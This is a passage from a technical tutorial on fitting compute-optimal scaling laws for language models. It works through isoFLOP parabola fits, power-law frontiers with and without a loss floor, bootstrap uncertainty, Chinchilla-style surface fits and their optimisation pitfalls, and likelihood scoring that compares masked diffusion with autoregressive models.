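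## Fitting the loss curves and the frontier, with a worked example

A finished sweep is a table of final losses, one for each model size at each compute budget. The efficiency frontier comes from fitting a parabola to the losses at each budget, then fitting power laws through the minima. Wang and colleagues list the loss of every model they trained, so a reader can repeat the calculation by hand. The example below uses their autoregressive runs.

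### A parabola through seven losses

The first parabola is fitted to the seven runs at 6×10^18 FLOPs, with loss as a function of x = log10 N and N in millions of parameters. On this scale, halving and doubling the model size are steps of equal length, and the loss curve is roughly symmetrical about its minimum. Plotted against N itself, the curve would be steep to the left of the minimum and long and shallow to the right.

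Least squares picks the parabola with the smallest sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the measured loss minus the fitted loss. The arithmetic is more numerically stable if we use u = x − 2.3522, where 2.3522 is the average x, and y = loss − 2.85.

| Parameters (millions) | x | u | Measured loss | Fitted loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 1.8195 | −0.5327 | 2.8782 | 2.8789 | −0.0007 |
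| 113 | 2.0531 | −0.2992 | 2.8507 | 2.8472 | +0.0035 |
| 170 | 2.2304 | −0.1218 | 2.8365 | 2.8387 | −0.0022 |
| 231 | 2.3636 | 0.0114 | 2.8373 | 2.8412 | −0.0039 |
| 336 | 2.5263 | 0.1741 | 2.8558 | 2.8546 | +0.0012 |
| 472 | 2.6739 | 0.3217 | 2.8818 | 2.8765 | +0.0053 |
| 629 | 2.7987 | 0.4464 | 2.8991 | 2.9024 | −0.0033 |

For a parabola y = c0 + c1·u + c2·u², the sum of squares is smallest when three equations hold:

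7·c0 + Σu²·c2 = Σy

Σu²·c1 + Σu³·c2 = Σuy

Σu²·c0 + Σu³·c1 + Σu⁴·c2 = Σu²y

The terms in Σu drop out because the u values add up to zero. The sums are Σu² = 0.72131, Σu³ = −0.05219, Σu⁴ = 0.14009, Σy = 0.0894, Σuy = 0.01943 and Σu²y = 0.02111. Solving the equations gives c0 = −0.00935, c1 = 0.04247 and c2 = 0.21468.

The parabola is lowest where its slope is zero, at u = −c1/(2·c2) = −0.0989. Adding back the average gives x = 2.2533, which is 179 million parameters. The loss there is 2.85 + c0 − c1²/(4·c2), or 2.8385 nats. In terms of x, the fitted curve is

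L = 0.2147x² − 0.9675x + 3.9286

which is the same as

L = 2.8385 + 0.2147·(x − 2.2533)²

The second version shows the lowest loss, the best size and the curvature directly. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of models trained on text and images, uses the same formula for the minimum. It also limits the estimated best size to the range of sizes trained, so a badly shaped curve cannot put the optimum outside the data. A real isoFLOP curve is not exactly a parabola, which biases the result slightly.

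### How flat the bottom is

The curvature determines how much the loss rises when a model is the wrong size. A model k times too large or too small has a loss 0.2147·(log10 k)² above the minimum. The last column of the table converts this increase into the extra compute needed to offset it, using the exponent of 0.0618 that Wang and colleagues report for autoregressive models.

| Error in model size | Extra loss (nats) | Equivalent extra compute |
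|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.002 | 1% |
| 1.5 times | 0.007 | 4% |
| 2 times | 0.019 | 12% |
| 3 times | 0.049 | 32% |

Missing the best model size by a quarter wastes almost no compute, and missing it by a factor of two wastes about a tenth of the compute budget. Because the loss curve is so flat near its minimum, the best size is also hard to measure. The losses at 170 million and 231 million parameters differ by only 0.0008 nats, well below the noise in a single run. The minimum loss is much easier to measure, because an error in the estimated best size hardly changes it.

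### From one budget to a frontier

The same calculation at the next three budgets gives the points below. The fits leave out the fifth budget, 10^20 FLOPs, which serves as a check. The percentages are standard errors from the usual least-squares formula, which estimate the typical error due to noise in the runs.

| Budget (FLOPs) | Best single run | Best size from parabola | Best number of tokens | Lowest loss (nats) |
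|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×10^18 | 170 million | 179 million ± 3% | 4.3 billion | 2.8385 |
| 10^19 | 231 million | 257 million ± 3% | 5.2 billion | 2.7414 |
| 3×10^19 | 472 million | 561 million ± 9% | 7.6 billion | 2.5505 |
| 6×10^19 | 472 million | 788 million ± 8% | 11.1 billion | 2.4537 |

The number of tokens is the compute budget divided by the FLOPs per token. Interpolating the full FLOP count between neighbouring model sizes gives about 1.40 billion FLOPs per token for the 179-million-parameter optimum.

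At 6×10^19 FLOPs, the best single run has 472 million parameters, but the parabola's minimum is at 788 million. The five largest models, from 472 million to 1.68 billion parameters, have losses of 2.4557, 2.4560, 2.4637, 2.4582 and 2.4680 nats, in order of size. These losses are almost level over a 3.5-fold range in size and don't rise steadily. The parabola's minimum is at a larger size than the best run because the losses at 206 million and 302 million parameters are clearly higher than those of the larger models. The loss at that minimum is 2.4537 nats, only 0.002 below the best run.

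### Three power laws

A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so ordinary linear regression can fit it. Let X be log10 C and Y the logarithm of the quantity of interest, with X̄ and Ȳ their averages. The slope is

Σ(X − X̄)(Y − Ȳ) / Σ(X − X̄)²

For the four budgets the denominator is 0.6154. With the logarithm of the lowest loss as Y, the numerator is −0.03915, so the slope is −0.0636. The same formula applied to size and tokens completes the set:

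Optimal size: N = 256 million × (C/10^19)^0.654

Optimal tokens: D = 5.17 billion × (C/10^19)^0.402

Optimal loss: L = 2.744 × (C/10^19)^(−0.0636)

With these exponents, the best model for ten times the compute is 4.5 times as large, trains on 2.5 times as many tokens, and has a 14% lower loss. The exponents for size and tokens add up to 1.056. They would add up to 1 if compute were exactly 6ND, but attention and the output layer take a smaller share of the compute in larger models, which leaves more for parameters and tokens.

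The number in front is the intercept, the value of the line at a chosen budget. With C in plain FLOPs, as in most papers, the loss law is 44.4·C^(−0.0636). The intercept of 44.4 is then the predicted loss for a budget of one FLOP, which has no physical meaning. It is also very sensitive to the exponent, so changing the exponent by 0.001 shifts the intercept by about 4.5% even if the line still passes through the same data. Comparing two methods' intercepts is therefore useful only when their exponents are equal. In that case, a method that gets 12% more out of each FLOP has an intercept about 0.7% lower.

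*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports roughly this gain for masked diffusion models trained on the simpler loss without the 1/t weighting. The change also lowered the best model sizes, which a fit to the loss alone would not have shown.

The size exponent of 0.654 is well above Chinchilla's 0.49. Excluding embedding parameters from the sizes and using the same batch size and learning rate for every model both push it up. Wu and colleagues also get about 0.65 for text with embeddings excluded, though their models use a mixture-of-experts design in which only part of the network processes each token. Regressing on the best single run at each budget, instead of the parabola's minimum, would lower the exponent to 0.48 on the same data. The loss exponent is far less sensitive to this choice.

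### Checking the published law

Wang and colleagues fit all five budgets and report

L = 40.95·C^(−0.0618)

At C = 6×10^18 FLOPs, ln C is 43.238, so ln L = 3.7124 − 0.0618 × 43.238 = 1.0402 and L = 2.830 nats. The parabola's minimum was 2.8385, about 0.009 nats or 0.3% higher. That is within the largest deviation they report for any of their laws, 0.5%. Because the frontier is so shallow, this 0.3% difference in loss is equivalent to a difference of about 5% in compute.

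The intercepts 40.95 and 44.4 differ by 8%, yet the two lines agree within 0.3% at all four budgets. The difference comes from the fifth budget, 10^20 FLOPs, where the four-budget law predicts 2.370 nats but the lowest loss Wang and colleagues measured was about 2.39. Adding that point lowers the exponent to about 0.062, in line with the published value. The frontier is slightly less steep at the top of the range than at the bottom.

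### A power law with a floor

The simple power law has no term for the irreducible loss E. The alternative adds one:

L = E + a·C^(−α)

The part of the loss above E now follows the power law, and the total loss levels off as it approaches E. On logarithmic axes the slope is −α·(1 − E/L), so it gets shallower as the loss falls. When E is zero, the slope is constant and the formula reduces to the simple law.

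Fitting three constants at once can be awkward because many combinations give nearly the same curve, so Wu and colleagues try a grid of values for the exponent α. For each value, the loss is linear in C^(−α), and least squares gives E and a directly. They reject any fit with a negative a, then keep the exponent with the smallest squared error in the logarithm of the loss.

Wang and colleagues scan over E instead. At E = 1.5 their exponent for autoregressive models is 0.147, more than twice the one without a floor. With that exponent, the four minima above give the last column of this table:

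| Budget (FLOPs) | Measured minimum | 40.95·C^(−0.0618) | 1.5 + 1.24·(C/10^19)^(−0.147) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×10^18 | 2.839 | 2.830 | 2.837 |
| 10^19 | 2.741 | 2.742 | 2.740 |
| 3×10^19 | 2.551 | 2.562 | 2.555 |
| 6×10^19 | 2.454 | 2.455 | 2.453 |
| 10^20 | 2.39 | 2.378 | 2.384 |

The version with a floor fits better, but the two curves never differ by more than about 0.007 nats. Its local slope goes from 0.069 at the smallest budget to 0.055 at the largest, while the version without a floor is a straight line with slope 0.062. Single runs in this sweep scatter around their parabolas by 0.004 to 0.008 nats, so the choice of formula is barely visible within the measured range, but it matters a great deal for forecasts at much larger budgets.

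### Error bars by bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the whole analysis on altered copies of the data. For an isoFLOP sweep with one run per size, a workable procedure is:

1. Fit the parabola at each budget and keep the residuals. Multiply them by √(7/4), or 1.32, because a curve with three free coefficients passes closer to seven points than the true curve would.
2. Make a synthetic set of losses by adding a randomly drawn residual to each fitted value. The same residual can come up more than once.
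3. Refit every parabola, then refit the power laws to the new minima.
4. Repeat this at least a thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of an exponent are the ends of its 95% interval.

The third step carries the noise from the first round of fitting into the second. An interval computed from the final regression alone treats the minima as exact, so it can hide this noise, especially when four or five points happen to fall close to a line.

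Hoffmann and colleagues got the range of 0.46 to 0.53 for Chinchilla's size exponent by resampling their runs. They drew 80% of the data 100 times and took the 10th and 90th percentiles of the estimates, which gives an 80% interval. A 95% interval would be about one and a half times as wide. If they sampled without replacement, the spread would be only about half the real sampling error, because the draws overlap so heavily. Published intervals are hard to compare unless they were computed the same way.

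The worked example uses standard error formulas instead of the bootstrap, and the two methods should give similar answers. Noise in the individual runs gives a standard error of 0.033 for the size exponent and 0.0007 for the loss exponent. The scatter of the four minima around their fitted lines gives 0.033 for size and 0.0016 for loss. The estimates agree for size, but the loss minima miss their line by more than twice what run-to-run noise would explain. They lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, as they would if the frontier were levelling off. With four points, this could still be chance.

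Bootstrapping cannot detect an error that all the runs share, such as a learning rate poorly suited to small models. It also treats the chosen formula as correct.

### What five budgets can determine

A straight line has two constants, so fitting one to five budgets leaves three degrees of freedom, and fitting one to four leaves two. A 95% interval therefore extends 3.2 standard errors on each side for five budgets and 4.3 for four, instead of the usual two. In the worked example, the interval for the size exponent is roughly 0.51 to 0.79. This rules out very little, since it includes values close to both Kaplan's 0.73 and Chinchilla's rule of equal growth. Leaving out one budget at a time is a quick way to see the same uncertainty. The size exponent then ranges from 0.63 to 0.71 and the loss exponent from 0.062 to 0.066. Both are highest when the largest budget is left out.

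Resampling whole budgets works poorly with only five budgets. Drawing five with replacement gives only 126 different combinations, and some of these repeat one budget five times, so they cannot determine a slope.

The height of the frontier within the measured range is much better determined. In the example, the standard error of the lowest loss at each budget is 0.002 to 0.005 nats, equivalent to 1% to 3% of the compute. That is precise enough to separate two objectives whose compute requirements differ by a factor of three.

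The floor is the least certain quantity. To get more information about it, Wang and colleagues fitted eight kinds of model together, one autoregressive and seven diffusion, with the same E for all of them. This makes 40 minima for 17 constants. A shared floor is reasonable if E measures the unpredictability of the text, because they scored every model on the same passages. They then fixed E at a series of values and refitted everything else:

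| E (nats) | Typical error of the fit (nats) | Autoregressive exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0059 | 0.062 |
| 1.0 | 0.0041 | 0.101 |
| 1.2 | 0.0037 | 0.115 |
| 1.5 | 0.0031 | 0.147 |
| 1.8 | 0.0039 | 0.203 |

A curve with a floor E fits the data better than one without, but any value of E from 1.2 to 1.8 fits almost equally well. The exponent nearly doubles over that range to compensate. An exponent from a fit with a floor is therefore meaningless without its E, and it cannot be compared with one from a simple power law. Wang and colleagues kept the simple law for their main results, partly for consistency with earlier work, and treat its exponents as valid only near the budgets they measured.

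Adding more budgets between 6×10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs would improve the estimate of E only slightly. The gap between a straight line and a gently bending curve grows roughly with the square of the range on the logarithmic axis. Over Chinchilla's 500-fold range of budgets, the gap would be more than 0.03 nats, about five times as large as over this 17-fold range and several times the noise in a single run.

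## Errors in the parabola fit and the alternative of fitting the whole surface

A real isoFLOP curve is not exactly a parabola, so the parabola fit misplaces the best model size. Researchers can avoid this bias by fitting one formula to all the runs at once, but that fit has its own numerical problems.

### The loss surface and the best allocation

The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues gives a loss for every combination of model size and training tokens:

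L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Plotted over N and D, it is a surface, and an isoFLOP curve is the slice where 6ND equals the budget. To find the lowest point of the slice, replace D with C/(6N) and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. The result is

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

This is the exact condition for the two penalties to balance at the minimum. Solving for N and D gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

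D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The two exponents add up to 1. If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5. With Chinchilla's published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the data penalty shrinks more slowly than the size penalty, so tokens have to grow faster. The exponents are then 0.55 for tokens and 0.45 for parameters. Along the frontier both penalties fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so the lowest loss is a power law with a floor at E.

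### How the parabola's minimum shifts

Let w = ln(N/N*), where N* is the best size at a given budget, and let K be the common value of the two sides of the equation above at that size. A Taylor expansion of the isoFLOP curve around its minimum, L*, begins

L = L* + ½K(α+β)·w² + (1/6)K(β²−α²)·w³ + …

There is no w term because the slope is zero at the minimum. The w² term is a parabola. The w³ term is negative on one side of the minimum and positive on the other, which makes the curve lopsided. If α equals β, this term and all later odd terms vanish, and a parabola fitted to evenly spaced sizes centred on the optimum has its minimum in exactly the right place. If α is larger than β, the curve is steeper for small models, and the fitted minimum moves towards larger models and fewer tokens.

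Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, measured the size of this effect in simulations. ("Approach 2" is Hoffmann and colleagues' name for the parabola fit.) They computed noise-free losses from the formula for 15 model sizes at each of five budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOPs, fitted parabolas and a power law, and predicted the best number of tokens at 10^24 FLOPs. They used a symmetric surface with both exponents at 0.31, the published Chinchilla surface, and a lopsided surface with α = 0.465 and β = 0.155. Open Athena's earlier web version of the paper lists the errors in full. In this table, a grid of ±4 runs from a quarter of its central value to four times it.

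| Centre of the grid | Surface | ±2 | ±4 | ±8 | ±16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the optimum | Symmetric | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Chinchilla | −0.3% | −1.3% | −2.9% | −5.1% |
| | Lopsided | −1.7% | −6.5% | −13.9% | −23.1% |
| At 3 times the best token count | Symmetric | +4.0% | +3.5% | +2.6% | +1.5% |
| | Chinchilla | +7.1% | +5.7% | +3.4% | +0.2% |
| | Lopsided | +19.2% | +14.4% | +7.0% | −2.4% |
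| Drifting from the optimum to 3 times | Symmetric | +6.1% | +5.2% | +3.7% | +1.7% |
| | Chinchilla | +11.6% | +9.8% | +6.9% | +3.1% |
| | Lopsided | +34.6% | +30.0% | +23.0% | +14.0% |

With a centred grid, the error grows with the difference between the exponents and the width of the grid. Carrying the w³ term through the least-squares fit gives a shift in w of roughly (α − β)·h²/9 for 15 evenly spaced sizes, where h is ln 4 for a ±4 grid. This estimate is within a fraction of a percentage point of the simulated errors. Widening the grid from ±4 to ±16 doubles h and so quadruples the shift. K cancels out, and the compute budget with it, so every estimated size is wrong by the same factor. The fitted power law therefore has the right slope but the wrong intercept.

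Real grids are rarely centred, because nobody knows the best size before running the experiment. An off-centre grid covers more of one arm of the curve than the other, and since neither arm is exactly parabolic, the fitted minimum moves. If the grid is off by the same factor at every budget, the error again changes only the intercept. Poor centring affects narrow grids most. For example, a ±2 grid centred on three times the best token count starts at 1.5 times the optimum, so it misses the minimum altogether. On the Chinchilla surface at ±16, the errors from lopsidedness and poor centring happen to almost cancel.

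A drifting centre is worse because the shift then grows with the budget. This changes the slope of the fitted power law, and the resulting error in predictions grows the further researchers extrapolate. Czech and colleagues found signs of off-centre and drifting grids in the published isoFLOP curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek, but they did not measure how far off the grids were.

The autoregressive example in the previous section has only mild problems of this kind. The middle of the grid is 14% above the fitted best size at 6×10^18 FLOPs and 25% below it at 6×10^19, whereas the offsets in the simulation were threefold. Even if α and β differed by 0.15, the lopsided shape would move the best size at the smallest budget by about 3%, which is no more than the standard error due to noise.

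### What a wrong allocation costs

Czech and colleagues use deadweight compute loss to measure how much compute an error in the recommended number of tokens wastes, which the percentage error does not measure. They take the recommended number of tokens for a budget C, find the model size that uses the rest of the budget, and calculate the model's loss. They then find the smaller budget that would reach the same loss with the best allocation. The deadweight compute loss is the difference between the two budgets.

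For modest errors, the formula for the surface gives a simple estimate. A model k times too large or too small wastes a share of the compute equal to about

½(α+β)·(ln k)²

On the Chinchilla surface, the 5.1% error from a centred ±16 grid wastes less than 0.1% of the budget. Even the 35% error in the worst simulated case wastes only about 3%.

The errors can be larger with real data. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 3.8×10^25 FLOPs. Czech and colleagues read the losses of Meta's smaller isoFLOP runs off a published plot and fitted them with both parabolas and the full surface. Their parabola fit gave a token exponent of 0.5368, which matches Meta's published 0.537. When extrapolated to 3.8×10^25 FLOPs, it gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than the surface fit did. They estimated the deadweight loss at 6.5% of the budget, or $1.4 million, with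 a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. The rule above gives nearly the same share for k = 1.6 if α + β is about 0.6.

This figure treats the surface fit as the truth. Nobody has trained a second model at that scale to see which recommendation was better. The evidence that the parabola fit caused the disagreement comes from filtering the data. Czech and colleagues removed points that lay far out on one side of a curve, and dropped whole budgets whose curves showed no clear upward curvature. The two methods then gave almost the same allocation, and nearly all the deadweight loss disappeared. On Chinchilla's data, the same filtering reduced the deadweight loss from 37.9% to 12.5% at a budget of 5.8×10^23 FLOPs, so a sizeable disagreement remained there.

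The smooth biases in the simulations explain little of the Llama 3 result. The fitted α and β were almost equal, and simulating data from that surface, with a narrow grid drifting to three times the optimum, produced a deadweight loss of only 0.2%. The irregular curves in the real experiment seem to have mattered much more. The smooth biases cause larger losses when α and β differ. The same simulation produced a loss of 8.0% for an audio and text model whose β is 1.56 times its α, and 10.1% for a multimodal model with a ratio of 1.91.

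### Fitting all the runs at once

A surface fit estimates E, A, B, α and β together from every run. It does not assume that any curve is a parabola or require the runs to fall on a few exact compute budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses for each run. They scored these differences with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only linearly with large ones, so that a few bad runs cannot dominate the fit. They then minimised the total Huber loss with the L-BFGS optimiser, starting from each of 4,500 combinations of initial values, and kept the best result.

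The fit needs many starting points because it is hard to optimise. A larger A with a slightly larger α gives almost the same size penalty over the measured range, so quite different pairs fit about equally well. Czech and colleagues measured the difficulty on noise-free data from their lopsided surface. The squared error rose about 3.5×10^11 times as sharply in the steepest direction through the five constants as in the flattest, a ratio called the condition number. Moving in the flattest directions changed almost nothing but A and B. An optimiser can therefore settle the exponents and stop because the error has nearly stopped falling, with A and B still far from their best values.

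The choice of runs can make this worse. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, analysed experiments that train every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, k. If D = kN and the exponents are equal, the two penalties merge into a single term, (A + B/k^α)/N^α, and no fit can separate A from B. If the exponents are close but not equal, the condition number for A and B grows as one over the square of the difference between the exponents. Of the 24 published designs they checked, 13 failed their test for a well-conditioned fit. Chinchilla's design passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter. An isoFLOP sweep varies this ratio at every budget, so its data also suit a surface fit.

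### The fault in Chinchilla's published surface

The best-known surface fit failed in just this way. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published plot. They left out five outliers with very few tokens per parameter and repeated the fit on the other 240:

| | E | A | B | α | β |
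|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406 | 411 | 0.339 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

The published surface gave different results from the other two Chinchilla methods. At Chinchilla's training budget, it predicted a best size of 40 billion parameters, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion. The refitted constants give about 72 billion. They also raise the size exponent from 0.45 to 0.51, close to the 0.49 from the parabola fit.

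Besiroglu and colleagues traced the fault to the optimiser, and Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed it. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it, which made the loss so small that the optimiser stopped too early. The same mistake made the error bars too narrow. In each bootstrap sample the constants barely moved from their starting values, so the published 80% interval for the size exponent ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The refit gives an interval about 50 times as wide.

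Rounding added further error. The paper prints β as 0.28, although the comments in its source file give 0.2849. With 10^11 tokens, this difference raises the data penalty by 13%. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* says that the developers of TeenyTinyLlama, a small open language model, and some of Epoch's own researchers had already relied on the faulty values by the time of the replication.

The corrected constants are not very certain either. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half its value. Czech and colleagues later fitted 217 Chinchilla runs below 10^21 FLOPs and got β = 0.459 with a squared-error loss and 0.408 with a Huber loss. The size exponents from these two fits were much closer, at 0.566 and 0.557, because the size exponent depends only on the ratio of β to α. Reusing a single constant from such a fit therefore requires more caution than using the allocation the fit implies.

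### Variable projection

Once α and β are fixed, N^(−α) and D^(−β) are known numbers for every run, and the formula is linear in the other three constants. Ordinary least squares can then find E, A and B exactly. Variable projection uses this to search over only two constants instead of five:

1. Choose a pair of values for α and β, for example from a 32 × 32 grid.
2. Regress the measured losses on N^(−α) and D^(−β). The intercept is E, and the two coefficients are A and B.
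3. Record the sum of squared errors and repeat for every pair.
4. Start a local search from the best pair, solving for E, A and B again at each step.

Wu and colleagues use a one-dimensional version of this to fit a frontier with a floor. Czech and colleagues require E, A and B to be non-negative, which rules out physically meaningless surfaces. On their lopsided example, the condition number fell from 3.5×10^11 to about 11. A two-dimensional local search then recovered all five constants almost perfectly from noise-free data.

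They also compared methods on noisy data from the lopsided surface, with a drifting ±8 grid. Over 9,216 fits per method, the worst error in the size exponent was 716% for the parabola fit, 44% for Hoffmann and colleagues' procedure and 34% for variable projection. A careless surface fit can also produce large errors, and a five-parameter fit from a single random starting point reached 296%. The test conditions were harsh. Some fits used only two budgets with four models each, and the noise was 0.05 to 0.2 nats, compared with roughly 0.01 to 0.05 nats in the real experiments they examined.

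In an easier test, with a symmetric surface and centred grids, no method had a systematic bias, but the exponent from the parabola fit still had about eight times the variance of the one from the surface fit. The parabola fit estimates three constants for each budget before fitting the power law, while the surface fit uses all the runs together. The simulations favour the surface fit in one respect, because the losses were generated from the formula it assumes.

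### When the surface fit is the wrong choice

Real losses may not follow the formula. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, von Rütte and colleagues tried a surface fit on their diffusion models, found it unreliable and a poor match to the data, and kept using parabola fits. Variable projection would help if the optimiser caused the problem, but not if the formula doesn't fit the losses.

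There is some evidence that the standard formula has the wrong shape even for ordinary language models. It assumes that the benefit of extra data does not depend on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) adds an exponent that links the two penalties. On one large set of runs, this lowered the average error from 0.77% to 0.41% for unseen runs within the fitted range, and from 1.48% to 0.47% for larger models. An error of 0.77% in the loss is equivalent to about 12% of the compute on Wang and colleagues' autoregressive frontier. Separate parabolas avoid the problem with the formula's shape because each one has to match the losses only near its own minimum.

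Even with a nearly perfect optimiser, several surfaces can fit the data about equally well but extrapolate differently. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard procedure with 3,125 starting points to four published sets of runs, including Chinchilla's and Llama 3's, then looked for other surfaces that fitted at least as well. At budgets far above the largest run, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the extreme surfaces by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread came from incomplete optimisation, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But on synthetic data, two curves with errors within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75. They also note that variable projection does not apply directly to the usual Huber loss on logarithms, which in their experience extrapolates better than squared error.

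This ambiguity is a particular problem for comparisons, because each method gets its own poorly determined constants. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) reports that separate surface fits for different optimisers were unstable, and proposes one surface with shared constants and a rescaling factor for each optimiser. That works if the methods differ only in how much they gain from the same parameters and tokens. It would suit autoregressive and masked diffusion models less well, since their best sizes appear to grow at different rates as compute increases.

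A compromise is to keep separate isoFLOP curves but replace the parabola with a more realistic shape. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) does this for 323 runs grouped into 18 narrow ranges of compute, and gets exponents of 0.52 for model size and 0.48 for tokens.

### Which fit suits which purpose

Fitting the whole surface by variable projection is a better starting point than fitting parabolas for choosing the size of a large model, provided that the runs cover a wide range of tokens per parameter and the residuals show no pattern. Parabolas are still a useful check. If the model sizes from the two methods differ by much more than their error bars, the isoFLOP curves need inspecting before anyone extrapolates from them.

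Parabolas are usually good enough for comparing training objectives at the budgets measured, because the comparison depends on the lowest loss at each budget, not on the best size. On the published Chinchilla surface at 6×10^18 FLOPs, a parabola fitted to 15 noise-free losses on a ±8 grid centred on the optimum puts the lowest loss about 0.001 nats too low, equivalent to half a percent of the compute. Centring the grid on three times the best token count increases the error to about 0.007 nats, or 3% of the compute. An error of that size hardly matters when two objectives differ by a factor of three or more in compute, but it could matter when comparing two similar architectures.

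The simplest precaution is to keep the model sizes within about a factor of four of the best size in either direction, and to add models wherever the first fit shows that one side of the curve is short.

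## Choosing a loss measure that is fair to each objective

Reading a compute multiple from two efficiency frontiers assumes that both losses measure the same thing, but the training losses of different objectives usually do not. An autoregressive model's training loss is its NLL. A masked model's training loss is its average error on the hidden words, so it depends on how many words the training procedure hides. The same network has a much higher loss when six in seven words are hidden than when one in seven is, because it has less of the sentence to work from.

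The best remedy is to compute the exact NLL of the same held-out text under both models. If that is impossible, researchers can use an upper bound on the NLL. Failing that, they can train both models further on a shared task and compare the results, or compare benchmark scores. Each of these weaker measures is also affected by something other than the training objective, such as the looseness of the bound, the recipe for further training or the choice of benchmarks.

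### The bound for masked diffusion

In symbols, the ELBO for a text x of n tokens is

−ln p(x) ≤ average over t and maskings of (1/t) · Σ −ln p(token | visible tokens)

where t is the masking probability and the sum runs over the hidden tokens. Dividing by n gives nats per token.

This average is the same as the model's average loss when it fills in the text one token at a time in a random order. To see why, take a particular set of k visible tokens and one particular hidden token. A random order reveals exactly those k tokens first, and that hidden token next, with probability k!(n−k−1)!/n!. In the bound, the same combination has a weight of

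∫ (1−t)^k · t^(n−k−1) dt, from t = 0 to 1

which equals the same number. The factor 1/t is what makes the two match.

The two-word text "cats sleep" shows how far this can be from the likelihood that matters. If a network gives "cats" a probability of 0.10 when both words are hidden, and "sleep" a probability of 0.50 once "cats" is visible, the product is 0.050. In the other order, the same network might give "sleep" 0.02 and then "cats" 0.40, for a product of 0.008.

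| Score | Calculation | Loss for the text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO | Average of −ln 0.050 and −ln 0.008 | 3.91 |
| Exact, random order | −ln of the average of 0.050 and 0.008 | 3.54 |
| Exact, left to right | −ln 0.050 | 3.00 |

The ELBO is higher than the exact random-order loss because averaging logarithms gives extra weight to the bad order. The remaining difference, from 3.54 to 3.00, comes from using a better order. A perfect model would have the same loss in all three rows, because the probability of a text does not depend on the order in which one multiplies its parts, but real networks can assign the same text different probabilities in different orders.

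If a diffusion model's upper bound on NLL is lower than an autoregressive model's exact NLL, the diffusion model is better on that text, but if the bound is higher, either model could be better. Comparing two bounds doesn't establish which model is better, which is why *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* warns against comparing likelihoods across families of diffusion models. Uniform-state diffusion, for example, replaces tokens with random other tokens instead of hiding them, and it has its own bound. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* reports that masked, uniform and mixed noise reach similar losses at large budgets, but those losses are bounds, so the exact likelihoods could still differ.

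### Exact scoring in the model's own order

Large diffusion models do not generate text in random order. Most use a fixed rule, such as filling in the position where the network is most confident. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, showed that such a rule makes the exact likelihood computable. The name stands for Deterministic Unmasking Exact Likelihood, and the procedure repeats the steps of generation on a real text:

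1. Start with every token hidden.
2. Run the network to get a probability distribution for each hidden position.
3. Apply the rule to choose a position.
4. Record −ln p for the true token at that position, then reveal it.
5. Repeat until no token is hidden, and add up the recorded losses.

In general, the probability of a text is a sum over every order in which the model could have produced it. There are at least n! orders, too many to compute. A deterministic rule gives one order a probability of 1 and all the others 0, so the sum has only one term.

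The method needs no retraining, but it is slow. With a 110-million-parameter masked diffusion model and 1,024-token passages, it took 1,328 times as long as estimating a bound from a single random masking. It also does not cover samplers that choose positions at random or revise tokens they have already revealed, so researchers still have to use a bound for many diffusion models that correct their own output.

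### How much of the diffusion gap came from scoring

Wang and colleagues scored the same masked diffusion models with the ELBO and with exact scoring under the confidence rule. At 10^20 FLOPs, the models needed 17.8 times the compute of autoregressive models by the ELBO and 12.8 times by the exact score, which is 28% less. The underlying change in loss is small. At 6×10^19 FLOPs, the best diffusion model has a loss of 2.922 nats by the ELBO and 2.870 by the exact score.

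Turok and colleagues found a larger effect when they re-scored Nie and colleagues' released models on up to 800 held-out passages. The multiple at 10^20 FLOPs fell 41%, from 15.9 to 9.4. They used left-to-right order instead of the confidence rule, and they extended the diffusion frontier to reach the autoregressive loss, whereas Wang and colleagues read their main figures from the autoregressive frontier. When Wang and colleagues extended their own diffusion frontier in the same way, they got 16.5 and 10.5, much closer to Turok and colleagues' figures. Scoring therefore accounts for roughly a third of the original multiple, and most of the gap remains.

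The choice of score can also change how the gap between diffusion and autoregressive training appears to vary with compute. On the released models, the loss exponent is 0.0645 for autoregressive training, 0.0626 for diffusion with the bound and 0.0661 for diffusion with the exact score. The gap therefore widens with compute under the bound and narrows under the exact score. Neither trend is well established, since the standard errors are about 0.001 and each diffusion exponent is within 0.002 of the autoregressive one.

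The ELBO is also looser for some designs than for others. Wang and colleagues found that block diffusion with blocks of 32 tokens needed 16.5 times the autoregressive compute when measured by the ELBO, and 9.6 times when measured by the exact score. Block diffusion appears to save 7% of the compute of full-sequence diffusion under the ELBO but 25% under the exact score, so a study that used only the ELBO would have missed most of the saving.

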